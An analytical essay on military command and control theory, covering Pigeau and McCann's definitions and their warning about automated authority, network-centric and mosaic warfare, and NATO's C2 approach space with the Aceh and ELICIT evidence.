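The theory grew out of a research program that the two began in 1993 at a Canadian defense institute in Toronto. They spent a year reading, attending military conferences and interviewing commanders from every service. They found so little agreement on the basic terms that they started again from their own assumption that "only humans command". They argued that only people think flexibly enough to solve unexpected problems in an operation, accept responsibility for success or failure, and have the drive to turn a satisfactory performance into an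 outstanding one. O'Reilly, in *The Future of Command and Control in the Canadian Forces*, quotes a passage from 2000 in which they call the assumption a "pivotal axiom" that technology, doctrine and training must support.

### What counts as control

Pigeau and McCann describe control before command, because control includes most of what an armed force has, such as its plans, doctrine and weapons. They divide control into structures and processes. A structure is a framework that narrows a problem. There may be endless ways to cross a gap, but people who already know what a bridge is can start from a short list of workable options. Maps, terrain databases and the organization of units narrow military problems in the same way. A process is a regulated procedure that applies a structure, such as the rules of engagement that govern when a battle group may fire.

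They formally define control as "those structures and processes devised by command to enable it and to manage risk". They mean the risk of failing to find a satisfactory solution to the mission.

Choosing one control structure rules out others that might have suited the problem better. Every control system relies on assumptions about typical enemies, places and resources, and more complex systems rely on more assumptions. *The Right Tool for the Job?*, a paper by Day, a major at the Canadian Forces College, gives the example of a radio, whose designers have to guess whether it will stay clean and dry and whether an enemy will jam it. At the port, an alarm that recognizes minelayers by their size and speed would miss a fishing boat dropping mines at night.

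Pigeau and McCann counted software and equipment among the most rigid kinds of control, and Day held that automating a process only makes it less flexible. That was a fair description of most military software at the time, but the definition of control does not require software to be rigid, and their description fits poorly with a program that can write a new plan when the old one fails.

### What is left for command

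Pigeau and McCann classify even doctrine and plans as control. In their account, command is the human work of inventing these things and changing them when they stop working. They therefore define it as "the creative expression of human will necessary to accomplish the mission".

They treat creativity as an ordinary ability, one a soldier uses to talk their way through a checkpoint. They cite the psychologist D. W. MacKinnon, who held that a creative process produces something original, fits it to a problem and carries it through. They define will as "diligent purposefulness", which needs both motivation and opportunity. They illustrate motivation with the work-to-rule, an industrial action in which employees do only what the rules require. Production slows because the rules never cover all the small problems that come up in a day. The employees are as inventive as before but no longer want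 to use that ability for the company.

Pigeau and McCann sort actions into two lists. The table pairs them with examples from the port.

| Commanding | Controlling | At the port |
|---|---|---|
| Creating new structures and processes when necessary | Monitoring structures and processes already in use | The commander invents a convoy system, and the staff tracks the ships in it |
| Starting and ending control, and setting the conditions for both | Carrying out established procedures | The commander decides what would close the harbor, and the crews follow the closing drill |
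| Changing structures and processes when the situation demands it | Adjusting procedures as existing plans provide | The commander scraps the drone schedule after the enemy changes tactics, whereas an operator moves one flight by the ten minutes the schedule allows |

Most actions mix command and control. When a soldier fires a rifle, deciding to pull the trigger is command, because the soldier has to judge whether the shot is safe and be ready to accept responsibility for a hit or a miss. Watching where the shots land and correcting the aim is control. If another person says exactly when to start and stop shooting, that person commands and the soldier only controls.

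Under these definitions, a platoon commander who passes on a company commander's order unchanged is controlling, and would be commanding only after altering the order to fit the situation. A soldier cut off from the group can command even with nobody to give orders to, and so can the pilot of a single-seat fighter. Since anyone can command in this sense, the position of commander serves to give chosen people the opportunity to command while keeping them within limits, which makes the chain of command a control structure.

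Whether a commander changes a relayed order is not a reliable test of whether he or she used judgment. One platoon commander might pass on the order without thinking, while another studies the ground, concludes that the order needs no change and passes on the same words. Both actions count as control under this test, although the second commander used judgment. An observer would have to know what each commander was thinking to tell the two cases apart.

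The definition also leaves out law and morality, so it covers acts that a definition based on lawful authority would exclude. Pigeau and McCann call the attacks of September 11, 2001, tragic and immoral, but also "perfect examples" of the creative expression of human will.

### Competency, authority and responsibility

A private and a general can both command in this sense, so Pigeau and McCann use competency, authority and responsibility to measure how much command each is capable of.

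Competency covers physical, intellectual, emotional and interpersonal skills. Authority is partly legal, granted by a government, and partly personal, given by peers and subordinates who trust the person. A guerrilla leader may have only personal authority, and a newly arrived officer may have only legal authority. Responsibility combines a person's own sense of obligation to the mission (intrinsic) with a willingness to be held accountable, by superiors and followers, for the authority one has (extrinsic). In this model, extrinsic responsibility does not exist until the subordinate accepts it, even if a superior has written down everything the subordinate must answer for.

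Leaving competency aside for a moment, they plot authority against responsibility and get four kinds of command:

- **Maximal, balanced command** combines high authority with high responsibility, and is what armed forces should want from their senior people.
- **Minimal, balanced command** combines low authority with low responsibility. Little can go wrong, but the person has little scope to change anything.
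- **Ineffectual command** is high responsibility with too little authority. Their example is Roméo Dallaire, the Canadian general who led the United Nations force in Rwanda and felt strongly responsible for a mission he lacked the power to carry out.
- **Dangerous command** is high authority with low responsibility. The historical examples they list include the massacre at My Lai in Vietnam.

They argue that authority and responsibility should both rise with competency. The good combinations therefore form a diagonal band through the three-dimensional space, which they call the balanced command envelope. A recruit with a general's powers would be overwhelmed and a risk to everyone else, while an expert given too little authority and responsibility would get bored and might leave. A small imbalance can help, as when a temporary promotion pushes someone to learn.

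The model has no units of measurement. Pigeau and McCann say that they divided the quadrants arbitrarily and that the exact shape of the band is a question for research. The model can be used to describe what went wrong in Rwanda, but not to predict how much authority a given captain should have.

### The warning about automation

In 2002 Pigeau and McCann also applied the quadrants to machines. They expected that the need for speed and accuracy would tempt armed forces to empower automated systems to take very fast defensive and offensive actions. Such a system would have authority but could not accept responsibility, which is dangerous command. The human commander would still be expected to accept responsibility for the system's actions but would have less authority over them, which pushes the commander toward ineffectual command. Pigeau and McCann asked armed forces to consider these effects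 carefully before empowering such systems, but did not ask for a ban.

The port's missile battery is such a system if it fires by itself under a rule that the commander set beforehand. If it destroys an airliner, the commander will face the inquiry without having had the chance to decide whether to fire on that aircraft. A more accurate battery would make the accident less likely, but it would not change who held the authority and who had to answer for its use.

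One can object that all delegation has this effect, since a commander who delegates authority remains responsible. The Canadian Army's *Command* (2018) quotes the public inquiry into the conduct of Canadian troops in Somalia, which held superiors responsible both for the decision to delegate and for their choice of delegate. By that standard, the port commander used real authority in switching the battery to automatic and can fairly be asked to justify that decision.

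But a ship's captain who receives delegated authority also accepts responsibility, so two people answer for the ship, while only the commander answers for the battery. The commander's position also depends on how much control over the battery remains. A commander who limits it to one narrow sector, knows how it behaves and can switch it off in time keeps a good deal of authority, but one who cannot predict or stop it keeps very little. The warning applies much more strongly in the second case, which a diagram with only high and low authority does not show.

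### Common intent

Because command and control also have to work together across many people, Pigeau and McCann define the combined term, C2, as "the establishment of common intent to achieve co-ordinated action". They first used this wording in 1996 and developed it in their chapter of *The Operational Art* (2006).

They define intent as an aim together with everything it implies. The explicit part is what the commander says or writes. The implicit part is what the commander leaves unsaid, assuming that subordinates already understand it from their training, their time together, and the law and ethics of their society. For example, a commander who orders ships to keep a channel open does not need to tell them not to sink fishing boats to do it. Stewart (2009), in *Mission Command: Problem Bounding or Problem Solving?*, explains their comparison of intent to an iceberg, in which explicit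 intent is the small part above the water.

Implicit intent works by ruling out unacceptable solutions. A military problem has unlimited possible solutions, most of them illegal, unprofessional or unethical. If everyone in a force has learned to reject those, the commander can narrow the remaining options and let subordinates find a solution among them. Without shared principles, the commander would also have to explain what not to do, which takes far longer because bad solutions greatly outnumber good ones.

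Pigeau and McCann see two ways to coordinate people. Commanders can give explicit instructions, which work well in familiar situations but generalize poorly to new ones. They can also let coordination emerge by itself, as it does among termites building a nest or children starting a game of street hockey, but it may not emerge when the mission needs it. The right mixture depends on how much knowledge subordinates share, how similar their reasoning ability is, and how committed they are. Strong commitment without the other two is dangerous because zealous people who misunderstand the aim can do a lot of damage. Complete common intent would require a unit of clones of the commander, which Pigeau and McCann consider undesirable because clones would tend to agree too readily and overlook better solutions.

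The evidence for this account is thin. Pigeau and McCann cite a study by Peder Beausang, who asked 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders to graph the effort they had put into making their intent clear during a year-long operation. Most showed high effort for the first four to six months and then a marked fall. Pigeau and McCann suggest that the commanders had grown confident that their subordinates understood them. But the graphs record only what the commanders remembered, and nobody checked whether the subordinates had understood. Pigeau and McCann concede that they assert the three factors "without empirical justification".

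Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer, ran an experiment to test whether subordinates act as their commanders intend. He had company commanders respond to unexpected changes in a battle, then asked the battalion commanders who had written their orders whether the responses matched what they intended. They matched in 17 of 32 episodes. This result may understate common intent. Stewart points out that Shattuck was asking whether subordinates chose the same action as their superior, and a different action can still fall within the superior's intent. In three of the 17 matches, the decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commanders accepted them because the subordinates were thinking along the right lines. Some of the other 15 responses might also have counted as matches by this looser standard.

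Written orders may also leave out what subordinates most need when they have to improvise. The psychologist Gary Klein examined 35 statements of intent from US Army exercises and found that only eight mentioned the goals of higher headquarters, while details of the plan took up more than a third of the text. Klein thought these goals might have been missing because no higher headquarters took part in the exercises.

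Stewart (2006), in *Mission Command: Elasticity, Equilibrium, Culture, and Intent*, argues that a force builds implicit intent slowly, through trust, expertise and broad experience, and that technology cannot supply it on demand. A force used to delegating can centralize temporarily when the risk is high, but a centralized force cannot suddenly start delegating. This argument was mainly about communication networks, whereas software that has learned from a large body of human writing may start with some of the general expectations that soldiers share, such as the one about fishing boats. It would still lack what a staff officer learns from two years of working for the same commander.

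### What the Canadian Army kept

Day found Canadian command and control doctrine "disjointed" and urged the armed forces to rebuild it on Pigeau and McCann's theory. O'Reilly, a lieutenant colonel, used their definitions because they focused on people, whom theorists of networked warfare often neglected. Day and O'Reilly were both students at the Canadian Forces College, where Pigeau and McCann had lectured on the theory, so the two students' support is weak evidence that soldiers more widely accepted it.

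The Canadian Army adopted much of their work. Its 2018 doctrine says it draws extensively on that work, describes control as structures and processes, and has a section on the balanced command envelope, with warnings about ineffective and dangerous commanders. But the doctrine also includes NATO's definition of command as authority. It tries to combine the two by saying that commanders express their will creatively through the authority they receive from the government and the chain of command.

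The two definitions are hard to reconcile. The same doctrine limits command to delegated lawful authority, exercised only down the chain of command. A private cut off from the group has no subordinates and so could not command. The Canadian Army therefore kept the advice on developing and promoting officers but dropped the claim that anyone can command. One practical reason was that a court needs a name and a date of appointment to establish who was in command, and cannot establish this from evidence of creativity.

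### Whether the premise is an argument or a definition

Pigeau and McCann include the word "human" in their definition of command and state openly that the definition embodies their assumption. This makes "only humans command" true by definition, so the claim is not evidence about what machines can do. Even a program that performed every action in the commanding column of their table would not count as commanding under this definition.

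Their three grounds for the assumption do make claims about the world, and later AI systems have weakened the one about creativity. In 2002 they wrote that even within the official planning procedure a human "must devise candidate courses of action". *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) discusses an experimental system called COA-GPT, which generates several courses of action for a commander. At a C2 research symposium in 2024, the consultant Richard Ellis heard someone argue that C2 takes a kind of human creativity that AI could never deliver. At the next year's symposium, his paper *What are all these people doing here?* (Ellis, 2025) called such beliefs unwarranted and pointed to a Google DeepMind system that had scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal.

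The medal does not show that the system could plan a battle, because a mathematical proof has no enemy trying to spoil it. But a correct proof of an unfamiliar problem is original, fits the problem and works the idea through, so it meets MacKinnon's definition of creativity. Pigeau and McCann could instead rely on later psychologists they also cite, who add intention and personal identity to the requirements. Creativity would then depend on who or what wrote a plan, and one could no longer recognize it from the plan alone.

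A new plan made by a machine also doesn't fit in their table. Producing it cannot be command, because no human did so, and it is hardly control, which means monitoring, following or adjusting what already exists. They might reply that people wrote the software, since they hold that all control comes directly or indirectly from human invention. But the programmers may never have heard of the port and could not have foreseen the plan. Crediting them with it would mean also crediting a general's former instructors with the general's battles.

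Drive is harder to judge. A program can work on a problem for a long time without tiring or deliberately withholding effort, but people disagree about whether it has any purpose of its own. For many tasks, this may not matter to the commander as long as the work gets done.

The argument from responsibility for keeping command human has held up best, because it does not depend on how capable machines are. Ellis proposes a thought experiment, the "Zero Person Headquarters", in which AI does all the work of a headquarters, and asks where people would still be necessary. The suggested difficulties include leadership, legal responsibility, ethical judgment and the loss of tacit human knowledge, but not creativity. The list is only a prompt for discussion, but it carries some weight because Ellis thinks the field has been too cautious about AI.

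Responsibility, however, appears in the model of command capability and not in the definition of command. The warning about automation is also hard to reconcile with the definition, because it places an automated system in the quadrant called dangerous command, which suggests that a machine can command, though badly. Pigeau and McCann could say that the machine only holds authority that should belong to a commander, but then they would need another word for what it does with that authority.

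The warning does not depend on the premise that only humans command. It applies to any machine that can act with authority but cannot answer for what it does. One could therefore drop the premise and say instead that armed forces should not let a machine perform acts of command unless a person has enough authority over it to answer for the result. Because this is a rule and not a definition, an army in a hurry could break it.

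## Network-centric warfare and forces that coordinate themselves

Pigeau and McCann doubted that coordination would always emerge by itself when a mission needed it. In the late 1990s a group of American officers and defense officials argued that it would emerge much more readily if computer networks showed every unit the same situation, an idea they called network-centric warfare. Vice Admiral Arthur Cebrowski and John Garstka presented it in the January 1998 issue of *Proceedings*, the US Naval Institute's magazine, and Garstka expanded it in a book the next year.

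### From shared information to faster action

AFCEA, an association for military communications, summarizes the argument as the Defense Department gave it to Congress in 2001. A well-networked force shares information better, so its members have a more accurate and more similar picture of the situation. With that picture, units can coordinate among themselves and commanders can decide faster. Both make the force much more effective.

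Forces move from a shared picture to coordination through self-synchronization, which Alberts, Garstka and Stein describe in *Network Centric Warfare* (1999) as an interaction between two or more networked units that share awareness and follow an agreed set of rules. For example, sensors in a tank could report its fuel and ammunition, and a supply unit could send more under a standing rule, before the crew asked and without an order from headquarters.

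Speed matters in command and control because targets move. In his *Statement before the House Armed Services Committee* (1999), Cebrowski described a long-range weapon that hit a moving target about 60 percent of the time if the crew fired it at once. If command and control took 13 minutes, the weapon was virtually useless, and he said there was little sense in buying it.

Cebrowski's main evidence was Fleet Battle Experiment Delta, an exercise in Korea in October 1998. The defenders had to stop hundreds of boats carrying North Korean special forces. The Navy sent its sensor data directly to Army helicopter units as well as to higher headquarters, and the units worked out among themselves which boats to attack. By Cebrowski's account, the number of boats that got past without being attacked fell by a factor of ten, with 15 percent fewer defending forces. Alberts and colleagues add that the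 mission took half the usual time. But some of the forces were simulated, and both accounts come from advocates of the concept.

### What self-synchronization requires

Alberts and Hayes (2003), in *Power to the Edge*, set four conditions for self-synchronization. Everyone must understand the commander's intent the same way, have good information and a shared picture of the situation, be competent, and trust the information, the equipment and one another. Units also need rules of engagement and rules of interaction, such as the one for sending the fuel barge.

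Competence and trust take the longest to build. Alberts and Hayes cite research suggesting that American plans in the Second World War became less detailed as commanders and units gained experience. They thought the members of a coalition must at least have exercised together successfully across the kinds of mission involved.

Their historical example is the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805. Fleets of the time usually fought in parallel lines, which favored the heavier French and Spanish ships. Admiral Nelson planned to sail straight at the enemy line and break it, turning the battle into fights between individual ships in which his better-trained crews would have the advantage. He explained the plan to his captains in a series of meetings. Once the fighting started, the captains could hardly communicate, but several times a British ship helped another that was fighting a larger enemy by attacking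 the enemy ship from the opposite side. The British lost no ships, while the French and Spanish lost about 20.

Trafalgar meets the conditions well, but it is weak evidence that networks produce self-synchronization. Nelson's captains had signal flags, but their shared picture of the battle came mostly from talking beforehand and from what each could see from the deck. Trafalgar better supports Boyd's view that people who have prepared together need few messages.

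### Control without a controller

Alberts and Hayes then redefined control. In what they call the Industrial Age approach, headquarters makes a plan, watches for departures from it and corrects them. This works only if the plan stays valid long enough for headquarters to send it out, judge its effects and replace it, which they thought was increasingly difficult or impossible. They also argued that nobody can impose control on a complex adaptive system, in which many independent actors respond to one another.

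In network-centric theory, control means that behavior stays within acceptable bounds. It emerges when people set suitable initial conditions, such as clear intent, enough resources and sensible rules of engagement. A port commander following this theory would choose good captains, give them all the same picture of the situation, allot the drones and say when ships may fire. The commander would expect a workable patrol pattern to develop as the captains responded to one another, and so would not draw up a schedule.

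In this theory, setting the initial conditions is part of command, so control is a result rather than a separate job. That leaves no obvious control job to give to a machine. Alberts and Hayes also treat command as a responsibility that many people share, and they say that no single person was in charge of most recent operations.

Costanza, in *Self-Synchronization, the Future Joint Force and the United States Army's Objective Force*, traces self-synchronization to complexity theory, which explains how order can emerge without a central director. But the same theory raises a problem for controlling a force by setting its initial conditions. Alberts and colleagues warned in 1999 that in some systems a small change in those conditions can produce a large change in behavior. If a battle is such a system, a commander cannot be confident that good conditions will lead to good results. Alberts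 and Hayes expect the people in command to keep monitoring events and adjust the conditions when necessary. That is sensible, but it brings back much of the monitoring and correcting that Alberts and Hayes wanted to replace, though less often and in less detail.

Some readers worried that if nobody was in charge, nobody would be accountable. Alberts and Hayes replied that accountability would become easier, because everyone would know the intent, the rules and the resources available. This shared knowledge helps to hold a captain accountable for breaking a rule, but it helps less if a supply ship hits a mine because two captains each reasonably assumed the other was watching the channel. The U.S. Army avoids that difficulty by making one commander responsible for the whole unit.

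Alberts and Hayes also used an experiment by Leavitt and Bahrami, who gave groups a puzzle that needed a piece of information from each member. Groups arranged as a hierarchy were fastest, while those arranged in a circle learned faster and had better morale. They concluded that modern networks could offer the advantages of both by putting everyone at the center. The comparison does not support this conclusion, because it covered only hierarchies and circles.

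### Fighter pilots with and without a data link

The best data come from air combat. In the mid-1990s the US Air Force flew more than 12,000 training sorties to compare F-15 fighters that had only voice radio with F-15s that also had Link 16, a data link that shows each pilot the aircraft the others have detected. The fights ranged from two F-15s against two opponents to eight against sixteen, and took place by day and by night. In every fight, a radar plane guided the F-15s and the opposing aircraft's capabilities stayed the same.

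| Enemy aircraft "destroyed" for each F-15 lost | Voice only | Voice and Link 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 |

RAND's *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (2005) tries to explain why fighters' kill ratio rose to about two and a half times its former level when they used the Link 16 data link as well as voice radio. By voice, the controller in the radar plane could describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, so one round of updates on the nine aircraft in a typical fight would take about 30 seconds. The researchers judged a report of a fast jet to be of little use after ten seconds. Pilots also had to work out a position from each spoken report while listening to the next one. With Link 16, they could see the positions on a screen.

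Pilots told the researchers that this gave them time to use better tactics. The wingman, who normally guards the leader, could also attack. One F-15 could chase an enemy toward other F-15s waiting with their radars off, which the researchers call tactical self-synchronization.

The sorties are strong evidence that the data link helped pilots win, but much weaker evidence for the steps between the link and the wins. Nobody had recorded how the pilots made their decisions, so the researchers inferred this from formal interviews with two pilots and discussions with four more. Their score for decision quality reflects which tactics the pilots' awareness would support. The concept's founders also helped to test it, as Garstka monitored the project and Alberts contributed substantially to it. The trial compared means of communication, with a controller overhead in both cases, so it did not test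 a force that organized itself against one directed from above.

### Dependence on the network, and interference through it

In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, a reply to the 1998 article, Marine colonel Hammes objected to its promise of total dominance and its use of business studies as support. Armies, unlike retailers, face opponents who jam their radios or shell their warehouses. Cebrowski accepted part of this point when he told Congress that war was "a fully two-sided game" and that enemies would respond with deception, stealth and mobility.

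An enemy could also respond by attacking the network. Alberts and colleagues called a network offering nearly universal information services the "entry fee" for the concept, and admitted that nobody knew whether the concept would make forces less vulnerable. A broken link could leave commanders acting on different information without realizing it. If jamming froze the display on one patrol ship, its captain might confidently act on a minelayer's position from an hour earlier, while the captain of the other patrol ship acted on the current one.

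A working network creates the opposite danger, because a superior can use it to interfere, as commanders in helicopters did in Vietnam. Alberts and Hayes call micromanagement a failure of the superior's duty. But their theory depends on superiors holding back, and the history they recount shows how hard that is. They report that Israeli forces regarded the German army's extreme delegation in the Second World War as the most successful model in history, but still kept the power to intervene because they feared losing control of key engagements.

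### Whether the concept centralized decisions

Clark and colleagues wrote in their mosaic study that network-centric warfare aimed to improve American decisions by centralizing them. They said it relied on theater commanders who could see clearly over wide areas and communicate with all their forces, and they cited Cebrowski and Garstka's 1998 article as their source for the concept.

The founders of network-centric warfare described a less centralized form of command. Cebrowski criticized centralization and top-down optimization in November 1998, according to GCN's *Cebrowski makes call for bottom-up IT* (1998), and said that enterprises as complex as military operations are best organized from the bottom up. Three months later he told Congress that forces could synchronize from the bottom up, as a market does, and called centralized control of information "a folly". Alberts and colleagues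 expected decisions to move toward the units doing the fighting.

Clark and colleagues can still find some support in the founders' own work. One of the main examples in the 1999 book is the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, which combines radar data from several ships and aircraft. In one mode, a single air defense commander controls every connected weapon. Alberts and Hayes also wrote that a robust network would allow almost complete centralization, and that central control might be desirable in a crisis or when weapons of mass effect are involved. Later observers remembered the concept's promise of clarity more than its warnings. World Politics Review's *Over the Horizon* describes it as offering to eliminate the fog of war, although Alberts and colleagues had written that war would always have fog and friction.

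The founders' texts therefore contradict Clark and colleagues on what the concept was for. Clark and colleagues' claim is easier to defend if they mean that the same network lets a general centralize command, but that is a criticism of how armed forces might use the concept. Showing that armed forces did use it that way would require evidence from actual headquarters, which an article recommending the concept cannot provide.

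### What mosaic warfare keeps and changes

Network-centric warfare and mosaic warfare both spread forces out and connect them so that one unit can use what another detects. Alberts and colleagues also imagined temporary organizations that would form for one task, last for minutes or months and then release their people and equipment, which is close to the mosaic idea of a force package. Jensen and Paschkewitz (2019) acknowledge that neither networked forces nor forces assembled for a particular task are new, but say that the speed and complexity the mosaic approach allows are. Paschkewitz managed the mosaic study for DARPA.

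| | Network-centric warfare | Mosaic warfare |
|---|---|---|
| Forces | Mainly existing ships, aircraft and units, linked together | Many smaller, simpler units alongside the existing ones |
| Communications | A nearly universal network | Links that an enemy will contest and often break |
| Matching units to tasks | Units coordinate among themselves, with software pairing some weapons and targets | Software proposes the units and the plan, and a commander decides |

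Clark and colleagues also say their approach differs by trying to worsen the enemy's decisions as well as improve American ones. This difference is smaller than they suggest, since Cebrowski told Congress that the military had to attack an adversary's knowledge and protect its own.

Automatic assignment is not entirely new either. Cebrowski listed "high speed automated assignment of resources to need" among the things network-centric warfare needed. The Cooperative Engagement Capability has a mode in which software assigns weapons to incoming targets, because people could not make so many decisions in time. Alberts and colleagues nevertheless insisted that they did not want to turn the battle over to the network. Mosaic warfare extends automation from choosing which missile to fire at a target to choosing which ships, drones and troops should carry out a task, and how.

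Clark and colleagues want the software partly because they doubt that self-reliant junior officers are enough. They argue that an officer cut off from headquarters has no planning staff and may choose badly or fall back on standard tactics that an enemy can predict. Network-centric warfare dealt with the limits of headquarters by relying on the judgment of subordinates who shared a picture of the battlefield. Mosaic warfare would give those subordinates a program to do some of the work of a staff.

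The larger break is that Clark and colleagues would let command relationships follow whichever communications links still work, an approach they call context-centric C3. They think the Pentagon's networks have failed partly because it chose a command structure first and then tried to build a network everywhere to support it, which may be impossible or unaffordable. Under their approach, if the port commander lost contact with a patrol ship, the commander's software would no longer count the ship as available to assign. At Trafalgar, by contrast, a captain who could no longer see Nelson's signals remained part of the plan because he already knew what Nelson wanted.

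## NATO's model of command approaches and its maturity levels

In 2003 Alberts and Hayes urged armed forces to spread information and decisions much more widely. In 2006 NATO formed a research group, SAS-065, with experts from 12 nations, including Hayes, and Alberts as chair. The group, however, held that the right degree of decentralization depends on the situation, so a force should be able to work in several ways and know when to change. It built on the work of an earlier NATO group, SAS-050, and on Alberts and Hayes's 2006 book *Understanding Command and Control*.

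### Three axes

The group placed different ways of organizing C2 in a cube, which it called the C2 approach space. The cube has three axes:

- **Allocation of decision rights.** Within one organization, this means how widely it spreads the entitlement to make decisions. SAS-065 mostly studied several organizations working together, and there it means how many of their own rights they have given up for the sake of the shared effort.
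- **Patterns of interaction.** This covers who deals with whom, and how often.
- **Distribution of information.** This is the extent to which each participant can get the information its tasks require.

At one corner of the cube the organizations share nothing, while at the opposite corner everyone can reach all the relevant information, interact with anyone, and take part in decisions. The axes are not independent, because people's right to decide affects whom they talk to, and both affect what they know. The five approaches that SAS-065 described therefore lie roughly along the diagonal between these corners.

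### Five ways to run a relief operation

The group's largest case study was the relief effort after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, mainly in the Indonesian province of Aceh. Three organizations working there might be the Indonesian army, a foreign navy with helicopters, and a medical charity.

Under *conflicted C2*, each organization directs its own people and has no contact with the others. The helicopters might deliver food to a village that the army had already supplied that morning, or land on the field where the charity was about to put up a clinic.

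Under *de-conflicted C2*, the participating organisations divide the work by area, time or function and agree to stay out of one another's way. Each gives up only the right to cross the agreed lines, and needs to know little more than where the lines run. But redrawing the lines takes time, and people who live near one may get help from neither side.

In *coordinated C2*, each organization keeps its own plan but links it to the others' plans where that helps. The navy might schedule flights for the days when the charity has patients to move. Such coordination requires regular contact and some agreement about aims.

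*Collaborative C2* requires a single shared plan and nearly continuous contact. The organizations pool some of their vehicles and supplies, and each then writes a plan to support the shared one. The charity can no longer decide alone where to send its surgeons.

In *edge C2*, nobody fixes in advance who decides what. A doctor, a pilot and an army engineer who hear that a valley has been cut off could organize a rescue themselves, then join other groups the next day. This is self-synchronization across whole organizations. Participants may choose to follow one person's lead for a while, which an outside observer might mistake for a more conventional approach, but they keep the right to stop.

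SAS-065 chose among these approaches mainly by whether the problem could be divided. De-confliction suits a problem that splits cleanly and stays stable, and coordination suits one whose parts affect each other a little. Organizations need to collaborate when the parts depend heavily on each other. Edge C2 suits situations that are complex, uncertain and changing quickly. By this test, van Creveld's advice to divide a task suits Napoleon's corps better than the infantry and artillery on the Somme.

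### Maturity as a choice of approaches

A group of organizations at maturity level 1 can manage only conflicted C2, and a group at level 2 can manage only de-conflicted C2. Levels 3 to 5 each add an approach to those available at the level below, so a group at level 5 can use every approach from de-conflicted to edge C2. It must also recognize which approach a situation calls for and be able to switch to it.

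More maturity is not always better, because it requires networks, training and time to reach agreement. SAS-065 thought that reaching level 3 might not be worth the effort for a force that expects only missions where de-confliction is enough. The need for coordination can also fall during an operation. For example, the organizations in Aceh might have managed with fewer meetings once deliveries had become routine. An annex to a later NATO report says that edge C2 is sometimes not the best approach.

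SAS-065 also suggested that organizations already using the edge approach might do better to keep it even when a less demanding one would suffice, because the situation could get worse and changing approach during a crisis is difficult. The group called this a hypothesis that still needed testing.

The group compared the available approaches to tools in a toolkit, which makes switching between them sound easier than it is. Stewart, the Canadian researcher who argued that forces used to delegating can centralize more easily than centralized forces can delegate, held that every force has a point of equilibrium. This is the degree of centralization its training, structure and culture have prepared it for. A force can move away from that point only for a limited time and under strain. He wanted forces to decide beforehand when centralization should start and stop, so that an emergency measure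 would not become permanent micromanagement.

### What the group found in Aceh

SAS-065 made six separate assessments of the relief effort in Aceh because different groups worked so differently. It rated how the groups organized themselves and how effective they were, using the same five approaches as a scale for both. For example, a rating of "conflicted" for effectiveness means the results were no better than would be expected from conflicted C2.

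| Group and phase | Allocation of decision rights | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Local officials, search and rescue | Collaborative | Conflicted |
| Indonesian military, search and rescue | Coordinated | Coordinated |
| Charities and others, search and rescue | Conflicted | Conflicted |
| Indonesian and foreign militaries, relief | Collaborative | Coordinated |
| Civilian organizations, relief | Conflicted | Conflicted |
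| All those remaining, reconstruction | Coordinated | De-conflicted |

Effectiveness never exceeded the level of organization, and was below it in three of the six cases. Local officials followed traditional practice and worked closely together within their own communities, but they were cut off from other places and had few resources. The militaries' senior leaders collaborated well, but the units under them mostly kept to their own organizations and habits.

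The group's study of Hurricane Katrina, which struck the US Gulf Coast in 2005, shows that organizations can also lose maturity without choosing to. The responding organizations had prepared together before the storm and reached coordinated C2 in some respects. When it hit, communications and the arrangements for working together collapsed, and SAS-065 rated that phase as conflicted on every measure. The response did not run properly until nearly a week later.

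These ratings are weak evidence that the approach caused the results. Members of SAS-065 had to judge each case from documents that were not written to study C2, and they were still revising the model as they did so. The same analysts also judged both how a group was organized and how well it did. The cases do show that people can apply the categories to a complicated operation.

### Hierarchies and edge groups in the laboratory

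SAS-065 had better-controlled evidence from ELICIT, an online platform for experiments on information sharing. Seventeen people try to work out the attacker, target, country and time of a future terrorist attack. The software gives each of them short facts, such as that a certain group attacks only at night, but nobody receives enough to solve the problem alone.

In the hierarchical version, 16 participants form four teams, one each for who, what, where and when. Each team has a leader and a website that the other teams cannot use. A seventeenth participant coordinates the teams and can see all four sites. The edge version has no teams or leaders, and everyone can use every site. In both versions, participants can also send facts directly to any other participant.

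The group analyzed 13 trials of each version at Boston University and the US Naval Postgraduate School, with 442 participants in all. It counted only answers from people with authority to give them. Everyone in the edge version had that authority, but in the hierarchy only the coordinator and, for their own part of the problem, the team leaders did.

| | Hierarchy | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized participants who gave correct answers | 14% | 59% |
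| Correct answers per thousand person-minutes | 2.38 | 6.42 |

A separate analysis of 37 trials in the United States, Portugal and Singapore also found that edge groups solved the problem more often and faster.

SAS-065 also tested robustness by comparing an ordinary set of facts with a harder one. It used a score that would be 100 percent if everyone knew the whole answer from the start. With the harder set, the score fell from 15.6 to 5.7 percent for edge groups and from 4.3 to 0.43 percent for hierarchies. Edge groups kept more than a third of their original score, while hierarchies kept a tenth. However, edge groups lost more in percentage points, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant.

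The main differences are large, but ELICIT tested an unusual hierarchy. Participants could only pass on facts. Team leaders could not give instructions, ask questions or explain why a fact mattered, so they had almost no way to lead. Members of the hierarchy also had less access to information than members of edge groups, which makes it hard to separate the effects of structure and access. Nobody in the experiment had to act on the answers, but a real force would have needed a way to decide whose answer to follow, since about two in five edge participants did not answer correctly.

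The results support wide access to information when a group has to piece together scattered facts, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a force should go without commanders once it has to act on those facts.

### Agility as a share of circumstances

A later NATO group, SAS-085, studied the purpose of maturity. Its final report, *C2 Agility*, defines agility as the ability to successfully bring about, cope with or exploit changes in circumstances, where success means staying within acceptable bounds. The group measured an approach's agility as the share of possible circumstances in which it succeeds.

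A simplified version of the Aceh operation shows how this works. Suppose communications either work or fail, tasks are either separate or linked, and conditions are either stable or changing, giving eight possible circumstances. Suppose also that de-conflicted C2 succeeds whenever tasks are separate and conditions are stable, and that edge C2 succeeds whenever communications work. The table shows which approach succeeds in each case.

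| | Communications work | Communications fail |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tasks, stable conditions | Both | De-conflicted |
| Separate tasks, changing conditions | Edge | Neither |
| Linked tasks, stable conditions | Edge | Neither |
| Linked tasks, changing conditions | Edge | Neither |

De-conflicted C2 succeeds in two of the eight circumstances, so its agility is 25 percent. Edge C2 succeeds in four, or 50 percent. An organization that could use either approach and always chose correctly would succeed in five, or 62.5 percent.

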